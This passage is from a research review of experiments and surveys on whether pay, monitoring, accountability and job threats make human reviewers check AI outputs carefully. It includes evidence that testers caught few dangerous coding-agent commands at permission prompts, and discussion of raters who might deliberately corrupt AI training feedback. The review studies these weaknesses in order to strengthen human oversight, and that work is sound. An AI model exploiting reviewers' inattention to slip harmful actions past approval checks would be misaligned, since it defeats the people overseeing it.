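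Anthropic was also promoting the classifier that performed better in the comparison. Its article doesn't list the commands or report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless ones in the experiment. A classifier that blocked 89% of all commands, harmful or not, would have had the same score. In Anthropic's defence, the result is unflattering to the company, which had relied on permission prompts as a safeguard in its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may do better when the stakes are that high, but this experiment can't confirm it.

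### Bonuses for accuracy

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared reviewers with and without a bonus. The reviewers, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. They could search the web, and some also had help from an AI fact-checker. The bonus comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of these correctly, and people working alone did better.

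Raters in the bonus groups could double their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings with at least 80% accuracy. The effect on accuracy was small:

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Raters without AI help, all 280 sentences | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Raters without AI help, sentences the AI got wrong | 61.4% | 67.1% |
| Raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations, all 280 sentences | 73.3% | 72.4% |

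The gain was statistically significant only on the sentences that the AI got wrong, and only barely (p = 0.049). With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. If the gain is real, it matters, because reviewers are there to catch the AI's mistakes.

The raters with a bonus also seemed to spend longer on each sentence. If so, the bonus increased their effort, but this did little to improve their accuracy. That is to be expected when reviewers are already willing and the task is hard. Jain and colleagues had explained to all the raters why fact-checking matters and asked them to put quality before quantity, so even those without a bonus may have been trying fairly hard.

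Practice seems to have helped more than money. Jain and colleagues later tested a more experienced group from the same pool, without a bonus or AI help, and it got 74.1% of the hard sentences right, about seven points more than the earlier group. The comparison was not randomised, and the better raters may have been more likely to return, but it suggests that many of the earlier mistakes came from a lack of skill.

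The bonus test also has weaknesses. Some raters may have thought the bonus out of reach, since someone who gets two-thirds of the sentences right has only about a one-in-twelve chance of reaching 80% over 30 sentences. The groups were also small, so for raters without AI help, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about eight.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether a bonus would stop people from trusting the AI when it was wrong. On sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters, and they still did significantly worse when both groups could earn the bonus. So saving effort does not fully explain why raters accepted the AI's answers. Some had probably read its argument and found it convincing.

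That result conflicts with earlier work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong, and found that a larger reward reduced over-reliance. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Anyone patient enough can check the AI's answer by tracing a path through the maze, but a long search may not settle whether a sentence about an obscure subject is true, especially if it turns up the same misleading page the AI relied on.

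*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also found no benefit from a bonus, but the bonus did not depend on participants' own answers, so the result is weak evidence about paying reviewers for accuracy. In the first study, 192 people questioned an AI about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and then chose between two answers. Half of them knew that they could earn an extra £6 if another copy of the AI, imitating their method of questioning, improved its accuracy by ten percentage points on 72 similar questions. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. Nobody won the £6, although one participant's method raised the AI's score from 75% to 84.9%, just short of the target.

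In a second study, which paid more, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each one, they read an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The first 67 freelancers earned $17.50 per question. The other 39 earned the same, plus a $15 bonus for each correct answer to 45 of the questions. Freelancers who received only the AI's answer were right 74% of the time, both with and without the bonus. Those who also received AI-written suggestions for their research were right 75% of the time with the bonus and 72% without it.

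Recchia and colleagues did not assign the bonus at random, and they changed the instructions at the same time, so the comparison is weak. More notably, 20 minutes of research left people no more accurate than if they had copied the AI's answer. The research also made them more confident in that answer, even when it was wrong. The freelancers were not lawyers, surgeons or speakers of Lojban, and a bonus could not give them that expertise.

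The bonus was also a poor incentive to check the AI's answers. Someone who copied every answer would have earned an average of $11.25 of the $15. Raising accuracy from 75% to 85% would have added only $1.50 per question. As in the economic models of accuracy pay, most of the money rewarded the AI's performance.

### Less effort when the AI seems sure

Several economists have measured how a reviewer's effort changes with the AI's prediction. In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The 1,501 participants in the first stage each judged 30 statements. They saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could also look things up. All earned 35 cents per correct answer and a chance of winning $20 that rose with their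 accuracy.

Participants worked hardest on statements where the AI's prediction was least certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated as equally likely to be true or false. In the second stage, participants saw the AI's predictions only some of the time. When they did, they consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%, and spent about 45 seconds per statement instead of 48.

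This does not necessarily mean that the participants were neglecting the task. If the AI gives its prediction a 95% probability and its probabilities are accurate, a perfect check adds at most five percentage points to the chance of a right answer, worth less than two cents of the 35-cent payment, so it makes sense to save effort for statements where the prediction is less certain. The participants were also more accurate with the predictions (72.3%) than without them (68.9%), even though they made less effort.

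Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much the lost effort damaged people's own judgment, leaving aside what they learned from the AI. The lost effort lowered the chance that their own information pointed to the right answer by an average of only 0.1 percentage points across all statements, but by 2.7 points for statements that the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true. The larger loss is more worrying for a reviewer whose main job is to catch the AI's confident mistakes.

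Overconfidence did more harm. When participants said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. They often overruled the AI when it was confident, although they would have done better to accept its answer. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that giving their own information the right weight would have raised participants' accuracy by 1.7 points. Participants earned money for being right, so their errors were not a refusal to cooperate. A larger bonus might only have made them search harder for reasons to trust themselves.

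Such reviewers add less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues used their 2024 participants' behaviour to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model, with web access. Sol alone classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. If people saw its predictions and made every final decision, accuracy would fall to a predicted 83.0%. The best arrangement would send people only the 13.9% of statements for which Sol's predictions were uncertain, with a predicted accuracy of 86.7%.

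### Recruiters "asleep at the wheel"

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a much-cited earlier experiment, seemed to show that reviewers perform worse when the AI they use is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates who were good at mathematics. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each person's score on a mathematics test.

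Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three systems, which gave the right recommendation about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. Recruiters with AI knew their system's accuracy and tried it on eight practice applications, with feedback. All recruiters could earn up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly rate. The main results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the "confidence-weighted score" below, greater confidence increases both the credit for a right decision and the deduction for a wrong one.

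| AI system | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Almost always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the 85% system had relaxed and let it do the work, while those with the 75% system stayed alert. The two groups' difference in time is large and statistically clear, but their difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference in their confidence-weighted scores is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

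The comparison with recruiters who had no AI makes the title harder to defend. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as those working alone. The gap between the two AI groups arose mainly because recruiters with the 75% system spent ten seconds more than those working alone, perhaps because a system that is wrong a quarter of the time gives them more to think about. As with Jain and colleagues' raters, the extra time did not clearly produce better decisions. The groups hardly differed in how often they clicked to reveal more of an application.

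The economist Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that the recruiters with the 85% system would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation, but overruling it lowered their score to 74%. For simple prediction tasks like this one, Collins would remove the recruiters instead of trying to make them more attentive.

Collins also noticed that the descriptions of the two systems differed in more than the accuracy figure. One said the system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other said "well" and "some". This wording may have changed the recruiters' behaviour, in which case an employer could keep the better system and describe it more modestly. The objection is fair but incomplete, because the recruiters could also judge the system from the eight practice applications. Collins doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but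 was more hopeful about the difference in time. The study dates from 2022, and Dell'Acqua's later article *The Cybernetic Teammate* still lists it as a working paper.

Since every recruiter could earn the same bonus, the experiment can't show whether more money would have kept them alert. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might help. But the job advertisement warned recruiters that they would have little information about each candidate, and incentives can't add the missing information about a candidate's mathematics score to a short application.

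### When higher stakes help

Rewards and accountability worked best in the mazes and the simulated cockpit, where anyone who checked could see that the machine was wrong. They did little for people judging obscure facts or points of contract law. This fits the idea that motivation matters most when reviewers can work out the answer themselves, but the evidence is weak because the experiments also differed in the size of the reward, what participants had to do to earn it, and who the participants were.

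If so, motivating reviewers may still work elsewhere, even though a bonus failed in a fact-checking experiment. An employer could first test what its reviewers can do at their best by giving a few of them plenty of time and a generous reward on cases with known errors. If they still miss most of the errors, they need training, better information or easier cases. If they catch nearly all of them but miss many in their normal work, changes to pay or accountability might help, although heavy workloads and long shifts could produce the same gap.

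Approving a coding agent's commands is probably more like the mazes than like contract law. A developer who knows the command language can often see within seconds that a command will delete a folder. Rewarding Anthropic's testers for stopping dangerous commands might therefore have raised their 13.6% catch rate considerably, though it would also have tempted them to block harmless ones.

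## Studies of workers who are watched, controlled or threatened

An employer that suspects its reviewers of approving outputs without reading them will probably start to watch them. It might record their screens, set a minimum time per item or recheck some of their approvals. Economists and psychologists have studied such measures for decades, mostly in call centres, data entry and laboratory experiments with students, and they make opposite predictions about the effects.

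Monitoring can affect a worker's effort in two opposing ways. The first is deterrence, since a worker who might get caught shirking has more reason to make an effort. The second is withdrawal of goodwill. Many people do more than their contract can enforce, out of pride or loyalty or because they think the employer treats them well, and they may stop if the employer shows that it distrusts them. Both can happen to the same worker at once, so when a study finds no overall change in effort, the two effects may have cancelled out.

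### A minimum that lowers effort

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, separated the two effects with a game. An agent starts with 120 points and can give any number of them to a principal, who has none. Giving stands in for effort, and each point given is worth two to the principal. Before the agent chooses, the principal can leave the choice free or impose a minimum. A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so principals would always gain from control if all agents were selfish.

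Different groups of students played with different minimums. Each agent stated in advance what they would give in either case:

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when free | Average given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Control forced the selfish agents to give a little more, but most agents gave less. With a minimum of 5 points, the loss from generous agents was much larger than the gain from selfish ones, and only the 20-point minimum was high enough to benefit the principal. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. When the experimenters imposed the same minimum, so that it did not reflect the principal's opinion of the agent, agents gave more than when the principal had chosen it. In a later version of the game,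 this negative reaction disappeared when the minimum applied to both players.

The size of the effect is in doubt. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the 5-point and 10-point versions four times, with 476 people in all. They still found hidden costs, but these were mostly too small to outweigh the benefits of control for the principal.

A minimum reading time for reviewers probably resembles the 5-point minimum more than the 20-point one. The employer can force a caseworker to keep each file open for 60 seconds, but not to think about it, so the rule gets very little effort from an unwilling caseworker. If the rule also annoys a conscientious caseworker who used to spend three minutes on difficult files, the employer may lose more than it gains. The rule should cause less offence if the law imposes it on every employer, or if managers also have to follow it.

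### False pledges at a call centre

Workers in a real job reacted to weaker monitoring much as the deterrence theory predicts, though not all of them did. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment at a US telemarketing company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations to a non-profit. The experiment involved 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Pay rose with the number of pledges, so employees could earn more by recording fake ones. To discourage this, the company called back some of the supposed donors.

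For the experiment, the company quietly called back more donors than usual, but varied how many of the false pledges it reported to each call centre. Where it reported few, employees thought checks had become rarer, but the researchers could still count the false pledges. This design is unusually good because weaker monitoring normally makes cheating harder to measure.

Employees recorded more false pledges when checks seemed rarer, but a substantial share of them did not respond to the change. Those who thought the company treated them well were less likely to take advantage of the rarer checks.

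The experiment is better evidence about deterrence than about goodwill. Nobody announced that checks had become rarer, so employees had no reason to see the change as a sign of trust. An employer that openly relaxed its checks might get a different response. Still, the result suggests that if an employer stops rechecking its reviewers' work, some of them will stop reading, though fewer will if they are treated fairly.

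*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, a field experiment by Flory, Leibbrandt and List, covered more than 6,500 donor calls by more than 80 call-centre workers. Paying workers according to how they ranked against each other raised their output compared with a fixed wage, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. An employer that ranks its reviewers by the number of errors they catch could encourage the same behaviour, particularly if reviewers can see or change each other's work.

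### Average effects of electronic monitoring

Employers now do much of their monitoring with software that records calls, keystrokes, screens or locations. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples, about half of them from studies done in 2009 or earlier. In the table below, a correlation of 0 means no relationship between monitoring and the outcome, and 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship.

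| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

All of these correlations are small. Suppose an employer monitors half its workers. If the correlation between monitoring and misbehaviour is 0.09, then 54.5% of the monitored workers and 45.5% of the others would be in the worse-behaved half of the workforce. Monitoring would account for less than 1% of the variation in misbehaviour.

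The averages also hide large differences between studies. Siegel and colleagues' estimate of that spread implies that the true correlation between monitoring and performance ranges from roughly −0.2 in some settings to 0.2 in others, and the correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. Monitoring probably helps performance in some workplaces and harms it in others, but the meta-analysis had too few studies to establish much about which workplaces those are. The clearest pattern was that monitoring systems that give workers feedback were associated with more stress (0.27) and much lower job satisfaction (−0.31), with no reliable gain in performance (0.05).

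The link with counterproductive behaviour is also weak evidence that monitoring causes it. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory. Most field studies in the meta-analysis compared monitored and unmonitored workers without assigning them at random, and employers may monitor more closely where people already misbehave. The measures relied on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues.

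The average correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in laboratory studies and 0.16 in field studies. A worker whose job depends on a recording has more to worry about than someone filmed putting pegs in a box for five minutes.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) came to much the same conclusions in a larger meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, which combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and they found more stress among monitored workers whatever form the monitoring took. The two meta-analyses draw on much of the same research, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An earlier version of the 2023 paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), reported that workers had better attitudes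 where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

### What an employer can see of a review

These findings apply only partly to reviewers, because the employer can see less of their work. An employer can phone a supposed donor and learn that they never made a pledge, or count a data-entry clerk's typing errors. Approving something without reading it leaves no such evidence, and an unwilling reviewer can easily fake keystrokes or time on screen.

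The closest equivalent of the donor callbacks is to recheck a sample of approved outputs or plant known errors among them. In the earlier calculations, a resentful reviewer with a bonus for catching planted errors caught about three times as many errors as a conscientious reviewer without a bonus. So deterrence may be worthwhile even if it causes a good deal of resentment, provided the employer can measure what reviewers catch. If the employer can measure only how busy they look, review quality depends mostly on goodwill, and monitoring risks that goodwill for little benefit.

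Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found that people perform worse when someone can see how often they disagree with the AI. Many employers will track this figure, which seems sensible because a rubber-stamper never disagrees.

Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "oven". They first chose a category themselves, and got 55% right. They then saw the recommendation of an AI that they knew was 85% accurate, and could switch to its answer. The workers knew that a human resources specialist would score them, and that the scores would help decide who could return for a second job at double pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

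| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Both differences are statistically clear. The workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and the workers were no more selective about which recommendations they rejected. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the other group's results, that group's benefit from the AI fell almost exactly to the level of the workers whose reliance was visible.

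The workers had been told that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI. They still expected a penalty for relying on it. When some of them returned and rated other workers, with money at stake for predicting accuracy, they did mark people down for using the AI. Three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Telling workers that the specialist already knew they had good records made no difference. Some said that this only raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

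The workers did a worse job because they wanted to please the evaluator, so neither deterrence nor resentment explains this result. A caseworker whose manager can see a 2% override rate might likewise reject some sound decisions to look independent. The pressure can also reduce overrides, as with the reviewer who stops overriding because each override requires a report. The direction depends on which kind of record the reviewer thinks will look bad.

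This fits with Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight-task experiment, in which students made fewer errors when they had to answer for accuracy. Almog's workers all had to answer for accuracy, and the harm came from adding a figure about how they reached it. The comparison with reviewing is limited because no worker's first answers were as accurate as the AI's, so nearly any extra disagreement with it was likely to be a mistake. A reviewer who is better than the AI at spotting certain errors might do useful work under the same pressure.

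### Algorithms as supervisors

AI systems monitor some of the people who review AI. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, ran four experiments with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. In two, people came up with ideas while believing a person or an AI was monitoring them. Those who thought it was an AI criticised the surveillance more and performed worse. In the other two, people remembered being under surveillance or imagined working in a call centre, and algorithmic surveillance made them feel less autonomous and more inclined to resist. In the call-centre scenario, presenting algorithmic surveillance as a way to help workers develop, instead of a way to judge them, reduced both reactions.

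*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) fits poorly with the idea that people resent a machine that has power over them and withhold effort in return, though the evidence above seems to support that idea. The researchers built a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 experienced players had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

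Human managers paid an average of 29 cents per round. An AI manager that followed rules designed by people paid 18 cents, which Dong and colleagues report as a 40% reduction. Its workers still rated their treatment as fair as other workers did, and reported no significant loss of motivation. Workers who got a lower rating than they had given themselves felt unfairly treated under human managers, but less so under this AI, probably because people read less disrespect into a judgment that seems impersonal. A harsher AI manager, which paid 11 cents, lowered both perceived fairness and motivation.

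The experiment does not clearly show that the harsher AI manager reduced motivation more than the milder one. The estimated effects were −0.14 and −0.07, and the uncertainty around the milder manager's estimate easily includes the harsher one's. The milder AI may have had a small effect that the experiment could not detect. The pay "cut" was also only a difference between groups, so nobody's pay fell from a level they were used to, and workers could not talk to each other. An employee who learns that a colleague with a human manager earns 60% more would have much more reason for resentment.

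Even so, the experiment suggests that harsh treatment by an AI doesn't automatically turn people against their work. Workers seem to need to perceive an injustice first, and they may be slower to see one in a machine's decision. That would also help explain why the effects of monitoring vary so much between studies. But reviewers are in a somewhat different position, because the manager who asks them to check the AI is usually a person, and they may resent that person's decision to bring the AI in.

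### Watched, but less responsible

Monitoring may also reduce effort without making workers angry. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) argued that monitored workers feel less responsible for what they do, as if whoever is watching had taken over that responsibility. In a survey of more than 100 US employees, those under monitoring were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions and deliberately working slowly. The survey cannot show whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first. But in an experiment with about 200 employees, those who believed they were under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat when they got the chance, and felt less responsible for their actions. Workers who thought their employer treated them fairly reacted less strongly, in line with the call-centre result.

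Losing a sense of responsibility could be particularly harmful in a reviewer, because organisations appoint reviewers largely so that someone is responsible. The design of the task can also cause this loss. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and the overseer had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The AI always left the right action available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash.

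Overseers with only one available action decided faster and more accurately; the greater accuracy was expected, since they had so little to choose from. Afterwards they felt less responsible than the others, less causally connected to the crash and less knowledgeable about the situation. Overseers with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Very few people in any group rejected all the actions, and doing so would not have saved the drone.

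So a small amount of choice seems to preserve a sense of responsibility, if the choice is real. A developer can approve or reject a coding agent's command, but if the agent answers every rejection with nearly the same command, the developer may feel much like the overseers who had only one option. Faas and colleagues did not test whether people who feel less responsible also check less. Overseers with one option had little to gain from careful thought, so saving effort would have been reasonable. Together with *Stripped of Agency*, their result suggests one way tight controls could turn willing reviewers into rubber-stampers, but confirming this would take an experiment with several further rounds of free choice.

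### Training a possible replacement

Reviewers who feel threatened by AI are the hardest to study in an experiment, because researchers cannot easily or ethically put someone's livelihood at risk. Harari and Amir (2025) studied a milder threat in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*. They asked 761 US workers in one experiment and 571 in another to imagine preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked an AI for help, and others that the AI had offered or supplied help without being asked. Unrequested help increased people's feeling that their competence was in question by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, and made them less willing to accept the help. Their reactions were no better when the AI politely asked permission first.

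This threat is to a worker's self-image, and in the first study unrequested help from a human colleague was about as threatening as unrequested help from ChatGPT. Harari and Amir measured only what people said they would do in an imaginary situation. A radiologist who feels slighted by an AI's unrequested second opinion might ignore it or check it with special care in the hope of finding a mistake.

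People change their feedback when they know an AI will learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Participants rejected more unfair offers if they knew their answers would train an AI to make proposals. They gave up money to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would not benefit from its training themselves. Many kept doing this after their answers had stopped training the AI.

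These participants were trying to improve the AI, but a rater with something to lose could make it worse in the same way. None of the experiments described here told people that their feedback would train a system that might take over their paid work. Some workers say in surveys that they have undermined their employer's AI, but an experiment could measure how often people do this and how much damage it causes.

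The nearest evidence is on the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back from the start because they expect their employer to respond to good results by demanding more. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, produced this behaviour in the laboratory and found that it nearly disappeared when employers had to compete for workers or workers for employers. Raters who can easily find other work may similarly have less reason to hold back to protect their current job.

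Most raters also have little power to protect their jobs by sabotaging a model. If 10,000 people rate answers for the same model, one person's bad ratings will barely delay it, and that person risks losing the work immediately. A purely self-interested rater would therefore rate honestly, or lazily, and leave the sabotage to others. A team of five specialists has more reason to sabotage if their corrections are the only training data for a system meant to do their job, because they could slow it down considerably and could easily agree among themselves to do so.

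## What workers and reviewers say in surveys and interviews

A rater who gives bad feedback to protect their job has reason to hide it from an employer, but might admit it in an anonymous survey. *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), by the AI company Writer, reported that 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admit to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. News outlets repeated these figures widely, but most of the acts Writer counted have little to do with reviewing AI, and some are not hostile to it.

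### What Writer counted as sabotage

The company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives between December 2025 and January 2026. Writer's announcement gave three examples of sabotage: entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds skipping AI training and ignoring company guidelines. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) adds tampering with performance reviews and producing poor work to make AI look less effective.

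In Writer's report from the previous year, *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), 31% of the 800 US employees surveyed said they were sabotaging their company's AI strategy.

| Act | Share of employees (2025 report) |
|---|---|
| Entered company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% |
| Use AI tools that the employer does not permit | 20% |
| Knew of an AI security leak and did not report it | 16% |
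| Tamper with performance metrics so that AI seems to underperform | "1 out of 10" for these four acts, either each or combined |
| Deliberately generate low-quality outputs | |
| Refuse to use AI tools or outputs | |
| Refuse AI training | |

The first act could account for nearly all of the 31%. If everyone who did it was counted as a saboteur, only 4% of employees were counted solely for other acts. A marketing assistant who pastes a draft into a personal chatbot to finish sooner may be breaking a security rule, but is hardly trying to make the company's AI fail. If "1 out of 10" covers the four least common acts combined, the 31% would fall to about 10% without the other three. If it applies to each of the four separately, the figure could be anywhere from 10% to 31%.

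The share of workers counted as sabotaging AI could be much higher if the definition included using personal AI tools. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, surveyed 574 people in Australia and found that 86% of those expected to use AI at work also used personal AI tools, either to be more efficient or to do more complex tasks.

It is also unclear how Writer arrived at the 2026 figure. It reports that 35% of employees have entered proprietary information into public AI tools, but it calls only 29% saboteurs. Writer must not have counted some of the people who did this as saboteurs, even though its announcement gives this as the first example of sabotage. It may have also asked about intentions, or the two figures may come from unrelated questions.

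One of the acts might be a failure to review. Futurism describes it as intentionally using low-quality AI output without fixing it, which an overworked employee might do without meaning harm. *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?* (Smith, 2026) describes it as intentionally generating low-quality output, which sounds more like sabotage.

Writer surveyed only employees who already used generative AI at work, which excluded anyone who refused it completely. TELUS Health's *The Mental Health Index* (2026) found that about half of workers in Canada use AI rarely or never. The respondents to Writer's survey also had non-technical jobs in departments such as marketing and finance, so the survey provides little evidence about developers who approve a coding agent's commands.

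Writer has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI agents to large companies and promises their IT departments full supervision and control. It benefits if executives see their employees' use of other AI tools as a threat, and the word "sabotage" makes the threat sound worse. In Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*, a Writer vice-president praises the research firm for "driving lead velocity" (finding potential customers faster) and credits their previous joint survey with more than 100 media hits. The employees' answers may still be accurate, but the individual acts deserve more attention than the headline.

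### Why workers say they do it

Of the 29% of employees who admitted to sabotage in 2026, 30% said they feared AI would take their job, Angelo reports. Another 28% cited security risks, 26% thought AI diminished their value or creativity, and 26% blamed a badly executed company strategy. About 9% of all employees surveyed therefore admitted to sabotage and gave fear of replacement as a reason, though some of them may only have used an unapproved chatbot.

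In the 2025 report, 28% of saboteurs said their company's AI tools were low-quality, and 24% said AI was adding to their workload. Someone who refuses to use a tool because it keeps making mistakes may be trying to protect the company's customers. This person could have what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions and still count as a saboteur in the report.

Telus Health, which sells health services to employers, blames poor communication for sabotage. Its Asia-Pacific head, Jamie MacLennan, told an audience in Sydney in September 2026 that its research was finding "a significant number" of staff who were sabotaging their company's AI strategy, according to Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026). MacLennan argued that destructive behavior is to be expected from people who hear that AI will take their jobs. The article gives no percentage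 or question wording, and MacLennan's phrase is nearly the same as Writer's, so it adds little independent evidence. Telus Health also surveyed 3,000 Canadians earlier in the year, and its questions about AI covered encouragement from employers, how often people used it, and efficiency.

Gartner published a report on "AI sabotage" in November 2026. According to a South Korean news article, *“일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요”... 전세계 직장인들 사이서 확산 중인 ‘AI 사보타주’* (Lee, 2026), the report distinguishes three types. Some workers pretend to go along with AI but act as if they can't use it well and keep working the old way. Some secretly use unapproved tools. Others distort their instructions to the AI or leave out necessary data, which makes the results worse. Lee reports no measurement of how many workers do any of these things. Gartner predicts that by 2028, employee resistance will prevent companies from recovering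 about half of what they spend on AI.

Blake (2026), in *47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail*, says Gartner surveyed 11,838 people across 40 countries and found that 47% of workers who were expected to use AI were resisting it. The figure is second-hand, and "resisting" could mean many things. It is also hard to reconcile with Gartner (2025), which found that 65% of employees were excited to use AI at work, unless many people feel both ways. Some workers clearly have mixed feelings. In a trade union's survey of 1,078 South Korean game-industry workers, which Lee also describes, 80.3% said AI had made them more efficient and 77.3% said it made them feel insecure about their jobs.

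Workers' opposition to AI can be much higher than in Writer's figures. Lee cites a survey of 169 union members at the call centre of South Korea's National Health Insurance Service, in which 78.1% said they tended to refuse their employer's demands to use AI and 88.8% expected to lose their jobs to it. The union members were answering for a report on what unions should do about AI, so any bias probably runs in the opposite direction from Writer's.

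### Resisting AI and neglecting to check it

None of these surveys asked people whose job is to review AI whether they actually do it. Resistance to AI is a poor measure of how well people review it, because a translator who dislikes machine translation may read every line looking for mistakes, while a colleague who loves the tool may approve its output unread. If such people are common, a workforce with less resistance could have worse oversight.

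Gartner's third type, workers who leave out data to make an AI perform badly, comes closest to sabotage by a reviewer. As raters, such workers could do similar damage by giving false feedback. Gartner's first type, workers who pretend to be incompetent, is hard to distinguish from workers who need training. Other workers overstate their ability. Smith cites a survey by the bank TD in which nearly one in three Canadian workers admitted to exaggerating their AI skills. A reviewer who has done so may approve outputs they don't understand, and an employer could mistake this for laziness.

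A better survey would ask reviewers how often in the past month they had approved an AI output without reading it, and whether they had enough time and knowledge to check it. Researchers have asked financial auditors a similar question since the 1970s.

### Auditors who sign for unfinished checks

An auditor works through a list of checks, such as comparing a sample of invoices with delivery records, and signs for each one after finishing it. In a premature sign-off, the auditor signs without finishing the check or noting that it is incomplete. Like a reviewer's click on "approve", the signature looks the same whether or not the work was done.

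*The Independent Auditor's Work Environment* (Rhode, 1978), a survey for a commission set up by the US accounting profession, found that more than half of the auditors who replied had signed off prematurely at some point. Later researchers often asked about a wider range of shortcuts, including skimming a client's documents and accepting weak explanations. In *The Impact of Time Budget Pressure, Personality, and Leadership Variables on Dysfunctional Auditor Behavior* (Kelley and Margheim, 1990), just over half of the US auditors surveyed admitted to at least one. In *A Survey of Time Budget Pressure and Reduced Audit Quality Among Australian Auditors* (Coram, Ng and Woodliff, 2003), nearly two-thirds did. As with Writer's figures, a longer list of acts produces a higher rate, so the later results do not show that premature sign-off became more common.

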